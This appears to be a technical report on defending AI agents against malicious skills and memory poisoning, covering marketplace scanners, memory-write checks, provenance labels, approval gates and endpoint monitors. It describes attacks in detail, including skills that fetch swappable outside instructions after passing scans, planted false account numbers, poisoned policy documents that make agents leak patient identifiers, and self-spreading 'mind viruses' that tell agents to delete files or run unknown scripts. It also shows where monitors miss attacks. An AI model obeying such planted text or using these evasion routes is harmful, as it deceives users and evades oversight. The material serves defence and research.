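Each detector in the table was tested on a different sample, so the table can't be used to rank them. All five studies used Cisco's scanner as a comparison, and its results show how much the sample matters.

| Sample | Scanner mode | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 622 real malicious skills (*Cloak and Detonate*) | Static | 99% | – |
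| 200 skills (Wang and colleagues) | With a language model | 96% | 23% |
| 140 skills (Truong-Le and colleagues) | Default | 91% | 55% |
| 456 skills (Ou and colleagues) | With a language model | 82% | 26% |
| 78 skills (Etteib and colleagues) | Not specified | 15% | 0% |
| 456 skills (Ou and colleagues) | Static | 7% | 4% |

The static version found nearly all the malicious skills in one real-world collection and almost none in another, probably because a few attackers dominate both. Most skills in the first collection, which supplied the 622, used a false prerequisite that a pattern rule can easily recognise. In the second, one new rule matching the template behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills could have raised the detection rate from 7% to about 60%.

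Some of the comparisons also favour the researchers' own detectors. Etteib and colleagues sampled from skills that their methods had flagged, so the sample probably contains few that those methods miss. Ou and colleagues ran most of the competing scanners with the same small model as SkillLite. This compares the designs fairly but may understate how well those products work with stronger models.

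### Warnings about harmless skills

In March 2026, marketplaces' own reports marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on Skills Directory as suspicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, doubted that nearly half of a marketplace could be malicious. They noted that scanners usually judge a skill in isolation, although many skills belong to larger software projects that make their purpose clear. For example, a skill that logs in to a server and runs commands looks alarming until it is read as part of a server management tool's repository, where such behavior is ordinary.

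The researchers drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis with a language model had flagged. For each of 2,887 combinations of skill and repository, a model compared the skill with the project's documentation and some of its code. The researchers also considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 combinations, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two people then checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign.

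This strongly suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but the method could clear some malicious skills too. A flagged skill remained suspicious only if its repository also looked suspicious, so an attacker who got a malicious skill into someone else's respectable project could pass. The 0.52% doesn't apply to ClawHub, which the researchers had to leave out because it hosts skills directly, without a surrounding GitHub project.

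Much of the problem on ClawHub is the meaning of "suspicious". In Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May, ClawScan rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. They describe "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it. One skill with this label, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It works as described, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without making this clear or properly restricting who can send them. A user would want to know that, even though the author meant no harm.

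The scanners behind these verdicts seldom agree. Of the skills flagged by at least one of ClawHub's three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict and SkillSpector flagged 7%, but SkillSpector flagged 75% of those with a suspicious verdict. This supports using several scanners, but it doesn't show which flags are correct, because the verdicts also came from a language model.

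Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the scanners' flags with human judgement in *After the Party*. Two reviewers labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, marking a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review. The researchers then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| ClawHub scanner | Flags the reviewers agreed with | Concerns it found |
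|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. ClawHub's scanners therefore missed many problems and raised false alarms. The pool was small and included only skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

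Xiong and Zhang's reviewers agreed with at least half of each scanner's flags, but Holzbauer and colleagues dismissed nearly all the flags in their study. The two teams studied different skills and asked different questions. A carelessly written skill can deserve a warning without being malicious. Users would probably find the warnings more useful if marketplaces separated evidence of an attack from advice about risky permissions.

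### A skill that passed before its content changed

Even a correct scan result can become outdated. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with the skill it had placed in a popular repository and advertised on Instagram. The skill contained no malicious code, but it directed agents to an outside web address whose content AIR could change at any time after the scan.

The Next Web reports that the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. Some of the 26,000 agents it reportedly reached were on corporate accounts. AIR kept the test harmless and collected only users' email addresses. The scanner results and the number of agents come from AIR itself.

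The scanners' verdicts were arguably correct for the files they had. ClawHub's daily rescans wouldn't necessarily help when the outside content changes but the skill's files stay the same. A sandbox test before the change would also have found nothing wrong. Repository context might even have made the skill look safer, since the repository was popular.

A scanner could instead warn about any skill that takes instructions from an outside address. Snyk puts the share of such skills on ClawHub at 2.9%, so the number of warnings would be manageable, though many of the skills would be harmless. Unit 42's money-radar case shows that the risk is real, because the publisher could change the recommended products at any time.

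### What signing, pinning and hashes would solve

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved an exact set of files. Signing would make impersonation harder if the user or the harness knows which key belongs to the genuine publisher. But an attacker can sign a malicious skill with their own key, and a thief who steals a publisher's key can sign in the publisher's name. At the end of May, signing was still a proposal for ClawHub's skills, according to Koc and colleagues.

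Version pinning keeps an agent on one chosen version of a skill until somebody approves another. It would have protected people who installed harmless copies in the August campaign on skills.sh, before attackers added the malicious code. But users also miss security fixes until they update.

Pinning matters more on marketplaces that link to skills hosted elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and Skills Directory that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories. Someone else could have claimed the repositories' old names and replaced the skills. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and reported the problem. They recommend that marketplaces distribute their own fixed copies, as ClawHub does, and verify publishers more strictly.

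A fixed content hash can enforce such a choice. The scanner records a hash of all the skill's files, and the harness computes it again before each use. If anything has changed, the harness does not load the skill until someone has checked it. *Cloak and Detonate* recommends this but notes that it would break skills that update themselves.

| What goes wrong | Signature | Pinned version | Hash check before each use |
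|---|---|---|---|
| The skill was malicious when scanned | No help | No help | No help |
| The publisher releases a malicious update | No help if the publisher signs it | Keeps the old version | Blocks the new files until someone approves them |
| A stranger takes over the repository | Helps if the stranger lacks the key | Helps if it specifies the exact files | Blocks the replaced files |
| Another program edits the installed skill | Helps if the harness checks it before use | No help by itself | Blocks the edited files |
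| Content on an outside server changes | No help | No help | No help |

The last row covers both AIR's test and money-radar. A skill could list the expected hash of an outside file, and the harness could reject any file that doesn't match, but this works only for content that is meant to stay the same, not for current prices or news. Unit 42 recommends comparing the servers that a skill contacts with those listed in its documentation. This can expose an unlisted server, but it can't detect when the owner of a listed server later changes the content.

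## How can agent memory be protected?

Agent memory is only useful if it keeps changing, so defenders have to keep checking it and can't freeze it at an approved version, as a registry can with a skill. They can reject a bad entry before the agent saves it, monitor the stored text, screen memories before they return to the context window, or require approval before the agent acts on a memory.

### Checks before an entry is saved

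Gao and colleagues tested a dozen defences on their MemPoison cases. The three attack columns below show the share of answers that matched the attacker's target at each difficulty level.

| Defence | Single false entry | Spread over several entries | Dormant entry | Correct answers with clean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
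| Language model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Combination of three defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stops about 90% of direct attacks, but only 56% of spread-out attacks and 64% of dormant ones. A note that a new server exists is harmless at the time the agent saves it, and a check strict enough to reject it would also reject many ordinary notes.

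Most of these defences lower accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The exception is the perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It lost a third of the correct answers and stopped few attacks. The tests without attacks check single answers, so they may miss the slower harm from a memory that leaves out useful notes.

AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, also considers who sent the information. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on its origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and future usefulness (u). Two fixed formulas then combine the scores into a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

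U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

AM-Sentry saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for instructions and 0 for facts. An instruction from an untrusted sender (o = 0.2) gets V = 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. But the false account number in the bookkeeper's example is a fact, so V is 0 regardless of who sent it. If the model judges the number essential but unreliable, U is 0.6 and AM-Sentry saves it. In the experiments, this setting still admitted about 70% or more of the poisoned entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

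In the strictest setting, one model judges each entry against seven criteria, including whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A second model checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. This setting admitted an average of 15% of poisoned entries with three of the models tested, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, so it depends on a capable model. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and an attacker who did would probably get more entries admitted.

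### A warning against text that copies itself

Some malicious text instructs an agent to save it and pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied such text in *Mind Viruses* (August 2026). They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it to others.

In one of their two setups, agents meet in pairs and exchange messages. The harness wipes their context after each session, so a virus can survive only in files. Each agent starts with an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md that the harness inserts into the system prompt. To create the viruses, the researchers had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. Four of the viruses also demanded an action:

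- write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to a file
- secretly alter git so that it marks every committed file
- delete files from the user's home folder
- run an installation script from an unknown source

All four spread between agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and the infection rate stayed fairly steady from one agent to the next. Agents that had saved the virus in SOUL.md, which loads automatically, infected their next partner in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. Files that load automatically therefore need the most protection.

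The researchers then added a paragraph to the default SOUL.md warning about patterns of thought that promote their own spread. Transmission on Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly stopped, and evolving new viruses against the warning did not restore it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to clean up its own SOUL.md.

This is an impressive result for a one-paragraph warning, but the warning describes exactly the attack in the test. A false bank account number contains no instruction to copy it, so the same warning may do nothing against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the viruses without any warning. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, but the result for Haiku doesn't establish that a warning would protect GPT-5.4 equally well.

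The warning can also disappear if it is stored in a file that the attacker can overwrite. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated social network, viruses made only of text failed to spread. A hybrid that combined text with an installation script had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash because the script replaced SOUL.md directly, which would also have erased any warning in that file. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread viruses but no evidence of very successful spread.

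### Watching memory files for changes

File integrity monitoring is the remedy closest to what endpoint tools already do. A monitoring program records a hash of each watched file and raises an alert when the hash changes. An endpoint sensor can add the name of the program that made the change. An npm script that overwrites memory files, as in Cisco's demonstration, should then be easy to spot.

Origin, the company behind the Brainworm demonstration, objects that agents have legitimate reasons to rewrite these files and that detection rules work poorly on prose. Both points are correct, but they are mainly reasons not to block changes automatically. An unexpected change to SOUL.md is worth reviewing even if no rule can classify the new text, just as an administrator might investigate an unfamiliar startup program before knowing what it does.

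Those reviews are practical only if the files don't change too often. Suppose a company has 200 machines, and the agent on each one updates its notes in ten sessions a day. That produces 2,000 changes a day, far too many to read. If people edit the instruction file on each machine once every ten working days, one person can check the roughly 20 changes a day. These figures are invented, but the difference in volume is a reason to monitor instruction files and hook settings closely and rely on other defences for the agent's daily notes.

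If the agent runs under its own operating-system account, an administrator can also make SOUL.md read-only for that account. Neither the agent nor a skill's script could then change the file with the account's ordinary permissions. The agent could no longer revise its own personality and rules, but many companies would not mind.

Ignoring small changes would reduce alerts but is risky. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a similar idea on agents' tool code, using a check that accepted an update if the new file was similar enough to the approved one. The threshold traded off blocking attacks against allowing normal maintenance, and small harmful changes could still pass. In a memory file, an attacker may need to change only a few digits.

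The reference hashes need protection too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that hashes the files defining an agent, lists them in a record stamped with a key, and keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before. By default, any program running as the same user can read the key and forge the stamp, so the stamp catches accidental changes but not tampering by malware with the user's permissions. A company can avoid this weakness by keeping the reference hashes on a server that the agent's account can't write to.

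Version control also records what changed. For a project's CLAUDE.md, a team can require a second person to approve each edit. The agent's own notes are usually outside the repository, but a scheduled job could save a version after every session. The history would then show each new line and its date, but not the email or web page the line came from.

### Labels that follow an entry

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from. Information-flow control uses these labels to limit what the text can influence. The bookkeeper's agent could use it as follows:

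1. In session 1, the agent opens the email that claims to be from Northgate Timber. The harness labels the text untrusted because it arrived through the email tool.
2. The model writes a note with the new account number. The harness labels the note untrusted because it came from untrusted text.
3. The harness saves the label in the same record as the note.
4. In session 5, the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay Northgate's invoice. The request is trusted, but the note returns from memory with its untrusted label.
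5. The model calls the payment tool with the account number from the note. The tool accepts only trusted account numbers, so the harness blocks the call and asks the bookkeeper to confirm the number.

The harness never has to judge whether the number is true. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the rule in step 2 is:

label(output) = min(labels of all inputs)

Inputs are hard to identify when a language model does the writing. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional tracking follows values through a program's memory, whereas a model paraphrases, summarises and translates. Untrusted text can also influence which tool the model chooses, even if none of that text appears in the call. The harness could treat everything in the context window as an input, but then an agent that reads email every morning would soon have few trusted notes, and the bookkeeper would have to confirm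 almost every payment.

Labels can also get lost between sessions. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested FIDES, an earlier flow-control system that keeps labels only during a session. In 101 of 110 test pairs, the label was gone by the next session, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

Their own attack uses a document that looks like a company compliance policy. The attacker uploads it once to a store shared by three agents that work together to write reports for executives. The agents retrieve it as guidance and include customer or patient identifiers in the reports, which privacy rules require them to leave out.

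According to the paper's abstract, four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results support this for only two, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents at upload. AprielGuard detected nothing even though its developers had trained it on memory poisoning. It had flagged all ten examples modelled on two older attacks, but the new documents read like ordinary policy.

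Ahad and colleagues propose a system that saves an "external" label with every uploaded document and, when it retrieves one of these documents, filters out wording that tells agents which data fields to include. This defence blocked 107 of 110 attacks (97%). The label survives between sessions, but the filter is much narrower than the payment rule in the bookkeeper's example. It removes only one kind of instruction, so it would leave a false account number in place.

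The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could reword the instruction to avoid the pattern. An agent could also summarise the document in a new note, which the system would label as internal. With health records, two of the models sometimes included patient identifiers even after the system removed the instruction, because those identifiers were common in earlier reports.

### Screening what comes back

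A check at retrieval can use information that was not available when the agent saved the entry, including the user's request and the other entries retrieved with it. This helps most with falsehoods spread over several entries. In the MemPoison results, preferring reliable sources at retrieval cut the success rate of those attacks from 52% to 17%, probably because they can fail if one entry is missing. It had little effect on attacks that used a single false entry.

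AM-Sentry also uses a language model to screen memories at retrieval, discarding those that are irrelevant, contain instructions from untrusted sources or contradict trusted information. Combined with the strictest check before saving, this screen reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. In one memory system that Torres and colleagues examined in detail, the score for matching a reference answer fell by at most 0.01 to 0.04.

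Other screens have been far more disruptive. Ahad and colleagues found that A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that different memories produce, blocked eight of ten legitimate regulatory documents and still missed half of their attacks.

They also tried ignoring the content and looking only at how many agents' queries retrieved each document. This separated poisoned policies from harmless documents perfectly in their test, because all three agents' queries retrieved the poisoned policies, while at most one agent's queries retrieved each harmless document. But a genuine company-wide policy might also be relevant to several agents, and an attacker could avoid detection by writing a separate document for each agent.

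### Approval before a sensitive action

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with an approval step and proves what the combination guarantees. In this design, the model that plans and calls tools can't read untrusted memory. A second model without tools searches that memory, and the planning model receives only a handle, a reference to a stored value that doesn't reveal its contents. Before PerMIT releases the value, a person or another model reviews it alongside its source and the user's original instruction, then accepts or rejects it.

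The first guarantee, Action Integrity, concerns tools that a company has marked as sensitive. Every value that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed or something the gate approved for that exact tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, user input and randomness but possibly different untrusted memories:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

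If everything the gate displays and decides is the same in two runs, everything the planning model does is the same too. Hidden text in memory can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays and decides. The researchers verified both theorems for a single user with the proof checker Lean.

PerMIT's proofs assume that the harness labels text correctly by source, that nobody alters stored entries, and that the gate displays values accurately. A script that edits memory files directly, like Cisco's, would alter stored entries, so PerMIT still needs protected storage. The guarantee about actions also treats every approval as correct. If the bookkeeper approves the false account number, the payment goes through and the guarantee still holds. The agent can then reuse that number with the payment tool in later tasks without asking for approval again.

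Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which attackers plant memories designed to steal data in a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model made the gate's decisions. Even when the gate approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results are weak evidence about PerMIT's security. The results for Kimi-K2.5 are more informative, because 80% of attacks on it had succeeded with one ordinary memory system.

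The effect on usefulness was mixed. On ordinary memory tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 99% with its best undefended system and 83% with PerMIT when GPT-5.4 made the approval decisions itself. The other three models scored higher with PerMIT, but PerMIT also searches memory differently, which may explain the gain. The researchers have not tested PerMIT against attackers who adapt their text to fool the model that makes the approval decisions.

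PerMIT also lets users share memories. Once enough people or agents have approved an entry for a tool, others can use it without approving it themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut each user's approvals by 38%. Sharing is riskier if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they all use the same model.

Waiting for the agent to mention a suspicious memory is no substitute for this kind of gate. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested coding agents with malicious memory files, which had a small and inconsistent effect on the security of their code. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, so users often had some warning. But agents wrote insecure code whether or not they had flagged the file. In one case, DeepSeek called the file an adversarial instruction and decided to ignore it, but still wrote insecure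 code for a task it had completed securely without the file.

### Clearing memory after an incident

After an attack, investigators may blame the model for failures that a poisoned memory caused. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing diagnostic methods to 64 failures caused by documents they had planted. One method identified the model as the cause every time, another did so in half the cases, and the third was inconclusive. A company that retrains or replaces its model because of such a misdiagnosis leaves the poisoned entry in place, and the new model may act on it too.

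They had more success removing memory entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and rerunning the task until the harmful result stopped. This found the responsible entry in 21 of 24 usable attack cases, with no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. It works less well when several entries cause the harm together, because the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

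Deleting the entry may not be enough, since the agent can repeat its contents in later notes, as happened in the MemoryDojo experiments. A more thorough clean-up would go as follows:

1. Stop all running sessions, because their context may still contain the poisoned text, and keep a copy of the memory and transcripts for the investigation.
2. Restore the memory to a version from before the first suspicious entry, and review later notes before adding any back.
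3. Remove the email, document, package or skill that supplied the text, so that the agent doesn't save it again.
4. Check instruction files, hooks and shell settings for other changes.
5. Replace any credentials the agent could have exposed, and review payments, messages and code changes made since the first entry.

If nobody can date the first malicious entry, erasing the whole memory is safer than guessing. The user loses preferences and project notes, but can usually rebuild the important ones. If a provider such as OpenAI holds the memory, the user's employer may have no earlier version to restore and may have to delete entries through the user's account.

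Saving a source and date with each memory entry would preserve that information even if other records of the entry's origin disappear. In Claude Code, for example, a poisoned note can outlast the session transcript, which may be the only local record of the conversation that produced it.

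## What do the new endpoint products for agents inspect?

A standard EDR sensor doesn't receive the prompts, tool results and session transcripts that would help explain an agent's actions. In 2026, several vendors began collecting them. Their products still run on the user's computer, but they now get data from the agent as well as the operating system. This helps most with tool calls and less with memory and skills, because their text can enter the context window without passing a point that the product is known to check.

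### Hooks, logs and gateways

An endpoint product can get data about an agent through hooks, logs or a gateway. With hooks, the harness sends the product a description of each step as it happens. Products that use logs read the files where the harness saves its conversations. A gateway is a server that carries the agent's traffic to the model or to its tools, so it can read and block the messages.

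| Source | Coverage | Delay | Dependence on the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | The steps that the harness exposes, with the text it passes along | Almost none, because the agent waits for an answer | High: the harness has to offer hooks, and an update can change them |
| Logs | Whole conversations, if the harness saves them | Up to an hour in Uber's system, which is too late to block anything | High: the product has to understand each harness's files |
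| Gateway | The messages to and from the model or tools | Almost none, if it checks messages as they pass | Lower: the traffic has to go through the gateway in a form it can read |

Uber considered a gateway for its own system. *ADR* reports the company's objections that a gateway requires changes to the agent software, doesn't work with streamed replies, and omits information from the user's computer, such as the installed packages. Other vendors have still adopted the approach. CrowdStrike is developing a gateway, and Microsoft inspects the network traffic of some agents that lack hooks.

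None of these sources fully records what a command does once the harness has started it. A product therefore has to match the agent's data with the operating system's events, as Holmwood did in the experiment described earlier.

### How Defender finds agents

In June 2026, Microsoft added two preview features to Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product, for agents that run on a user's computer. Discovery lists the agents, and runtime protection checks some of what they read and do.

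Discovery also lists MCP servers, which are programs that provide agents with outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each server gives an agent new abilities, often through third-party software, so security teams want to know which ones their colleagues have connected.

Shteinberg (2026) reports in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that Defender could recognise more than 20 types of agent at launch. Its inventory shows who uses each agent, on which device, and whether the agent may approve its own actions. A map shows what else the agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, a copy of ChatGPT Desktop is linked to an Amazon cloud account, and through it to stored files, servers and an encryption key. The agent has no cloud permissions of its own, but anyone who hijacked it could use the account's.

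Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of agent discovery at the end of October. According to Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026), discovery works on Windows and macOS but is still in preview inside WSL, the Linux system that can hide an agent from a Windows sensor. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tools could find 60 types of agent on Windows by November.

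These numbers make the inventory look more detailed than it is. Microsoft counts each type of agent only once per user and device, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as one entry. The June documentation lists agents and MCP servers as things Defender discovers, but not skills or memory files. Discovery can therefore reveal an unauthorized OpenClaw installation, but nothing in the documentation suggests that it would reveal a poisoned CLAUDE.md in one of those 15 folders.

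### Where Defender checks the agent's text

Runtime protection looks for prompt injection while the agent is working. Microsoft describes three points at which Defender receives data through hooks:

1. The user has submitted a prompt.
2. The model has asked for a tool call, but the harness has not carried it out.
3. The tool has returned its result, and the agent has not yet acted on it.

Suppose an agent opens a page of documentation that contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. Defender inspects the page at the third point, as a tool response. In Microsoft's example, it detects the injection and blocks the action. If Defender missed the instruction, it could still block the attack when the agent tried to open the password file or, later, to send the contents.

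*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's post about the preview, shows how Defender connects to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Defender adds its hooks through a Windows policy. Each hook starts a Defender program that has 12 seconds to finish. Tamper protection, an existing Defender feature, prevents unauthorised changes to the setting that turns the checks on.

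An administrator can have Defender block detected injections or only record them, which is called audit mode. When Defender blocks something, the user gets a message in the agent and a Windows notification, and the security team gets an alert. In audit mode, the action continues and Defender marks the alert as informational. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks. That seems sensible, since a false alarm in blocking mode interrupts the user's work.

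The preview supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which Miller's *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026) called a "narrow but important range" of agents. On 17 November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that runtime protection was generally available on Windows. Microsoft's *defender news* page names OpenClaw and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop among the agents it now supports.

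Support differs from agent to agent. A setup guide on jeffreyappel.nl, written while the feature was still in preview, lists OpenClaw under network inspection, not hooks. In this mode, Defender checks the traffic between the agent and the model for prompt injection. It can't do this for agents that use HTTP/3, a newer protocol for web traffic, or certificate pinning, where a program accepts only a particular server certificate. Network inspection also had its own setting, which the standard policy template did not turn on. A company could therefore have protected Claude Code and left OpenClaw unprotected without realising it.

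### Can memory and skills bypass the checks?

The June documentation doesn't specify whether an instruction file or skill that loads automatically passes through any of Defender's three inspection points. The way Claude Code loads text suggests some likely answers.

| Text | How it enters the context window | Does it pass one of the three points? |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md and the start of MEMORY.md | The harness adds them at the start of the session | Unclear |
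| Another memory file | The model opens it with a tool | Probably, as a tool response |
| A skill's name and description | The harness lists them in a tool definition | Unclear |
| The body of SKILL.md | The harness loads it after the model calls the Skill tool | Possibly, around that tool call |
| The output of a skill's script | The shell tool returns it | Probably, as a tool response |

The unclear cases matter most for memory, because an instruction file affects every session but is neither a prompt that the user has just typed nor the result of a tool call. Defender also connected to Copilot CLI at the start of a session and when the agent stops. The start would be a natural place to check instruction files, but *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* doesn't specify what text Defender receives there. The post also notes that runtime protection doesn't scan the text files on disk.

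Network inspection could cover more of the memory. A harness has to send its instruction files to the model, so OpenClaw's SOUL.md should be in the traffic that Defender receives, though Defender may not scan all of that text.

Defender could also check a note before it reaches the disk if an agent saves it with a file-editing tool. It could not check the edits made by Cisco's malicious npm package in this way, because the package's script changed the memory files directly. The installation command passes through the agent, but the edits happen inside a program that the command starts.

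Defender scans for prompt injection, so it may miss false data that contains no instruction. It could check the bookkeeper's false account number twice, first in the email and later in the request to the payment tool, and find nothing either time. The flow-control labels described earlier suit this case better.

### What other vendors have released

CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September to succeed the agent-monitoring product it had promoted in July. The company says Guardian links a supported agent's prompts, skill use, tool calls and MCP servers to the system events that follow. An analyst investigating a suspicious command could then see what the user had asked for and which skill the agent was using. Guardian also finds agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, and lets customers stop types of agent they have not approved.

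Those links would supply the reasons that process lineage lacks. Recording skill use also goes beyond what Microsoft describes. However, a record that the agent used a skill doesn't prove that the skill's text caused a particular action, especially when the context window also contains memory and web pages. CrowdStrike calls the result a "direct causal chain", but its announcement gives no detection or error rates.

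Several features that vendors announced this year were not ready at the time:

| Product | Feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Discovery on Windows and macOS | Generally available since October |
| Defender | Runtime protection on Windows | Generally available since November |
| Defender | Discovery inside WSL | Preview |
| Falcon Guardian | Agent discovery and links to system events | Presented as part of the product in September |
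| Falcon Guardian | Gateway for AI traffic | Not yet in beta in September; release planned for the fourth quarter |
| Falcon Guardian | Monitoring and response by CrowdStrike's analysts | Announced in September for later in the third quarter |

In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Koi, the company that had reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi's technology could help an endpoint product examine a skill before an agent uses it, but the purchase alone doesn't mean that Palo Alto's existing customers have that protection.

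Cisco describes such a check in its product DefenseClaw, which scans a skill when someone installs it with DefenseClaw's own command and watches the relevant folders for skills that arrive another way. This closes one gap left by hooks, because the scan can happen before any session loads the skill. The scanner still has to decide whether the text is malicious, and the results for marketplace scanners show how often such decisions are wrong. Timeplus' *Introducing AgentGuard* describes a product that records which skills agents load and what they write to memory. That history would be useful to an investigator even if no detector had recognised a false memory entry.

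### Uber's detection system

Uber has published much more about its system, ADR, than the vendors have about theirs. When Uber described ADR, it had been running for over ten months and had reached more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

Its sensor runs once an hour on employees' Macs and takes about 0.18 seconds each time. It reads the databases and log files of the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Cline, and reconstructs each session from them. The record includes the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the MCP tool calls with their results. The sensor also lists the MCP servers and software packages on the machine.

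A detector on Uber's servers then checks the sessions in two stages. In the published tests, GPT-4o first read every session and cleared only those that seemed plainly harmless. It passed the rest to Claude Sonnet 4, which could look up the source code of the tools involved, a library of known attacks and the company's security policies. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent then reads private keys and contacts an outside server, the first model should pass the session on, and the second can check whether the tool had a legitimate reason to do either.

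A cheaper first stage saves money. It settled 41% of the test tasks in an average of 2.3 seconds, while those that went on to the second model took about 30 seconds. The average cost was 2.4 cents per task. If real sessions cost the same, checking 10,000 a day would cost about $240 a day.

Before deployment, Uber also runs a program called the Explorer to find attacks that the detector might miss. The program starts from known attacks, makes variations, tries them in a sandbox and gives each one a score:

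F = ε × σ × τ^α

Here ε measures how far the attack gets, σ how harmless it looks and τ how much damage it could do. Uber set α to 1.2, which gives damage slightly more weight. The Explorer keeps the highest-scoring attacks, varies them and repeats the process. Useful discoveries go into the library that the second model consults.

Uber tested ADR on ADR-Bench, its own collection of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. ADR detected 28 of the 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. Three existing detectors did considerably worse.

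| Detector | Attacks detected, of 42 | Harmless tasks flagged, of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

LlamaFirewall, from Meta, did much better at finding attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. It caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks. ADR caught all 38, with three false alarms. LlamaFirewall's results suggest that a product may detect injected instructions well and still miss many attacks of other kinds.

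### What the missed third means

ADR missed 14 of the 42 attacks in Uber's benchmark, and the misses were concentrated in certain kinds of attack.

| Attacker's aim | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain access or run code | 13 | 6 |
| Misuse permissions | 1 | 4 |
| Get around security controls | 5 | 0 |
| Manipulate reasoning or data | 5 | 4 |
| Disrupt operations | 4 | 0 |

Malicious skills fit best in the first group, which includes attacks through third-party components. Memory poisoning resembles the fourth, which includes false data and lasting changes to an agent's goals. There are no separate results for either, and the groups are too small to give a reliable detection rate. But ADR missed nearly half the attacks in the group closest to memory poisoning, and four of the five in which an agent misused permissions it already had. In both kinds of attack, each action can look legitimate.

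The cheaper first stage caused some of the misses. When Uber sent every task straight to the second model, ADR caught about five more attacks, raised two false alarms and cost 29% more. A company that worries more about missed attacks than about false alarms might prefer that setting. Without access to the tools' source code, the detection rate fell from 67% to 57%, whereas removing the company's policies made almost no difference.

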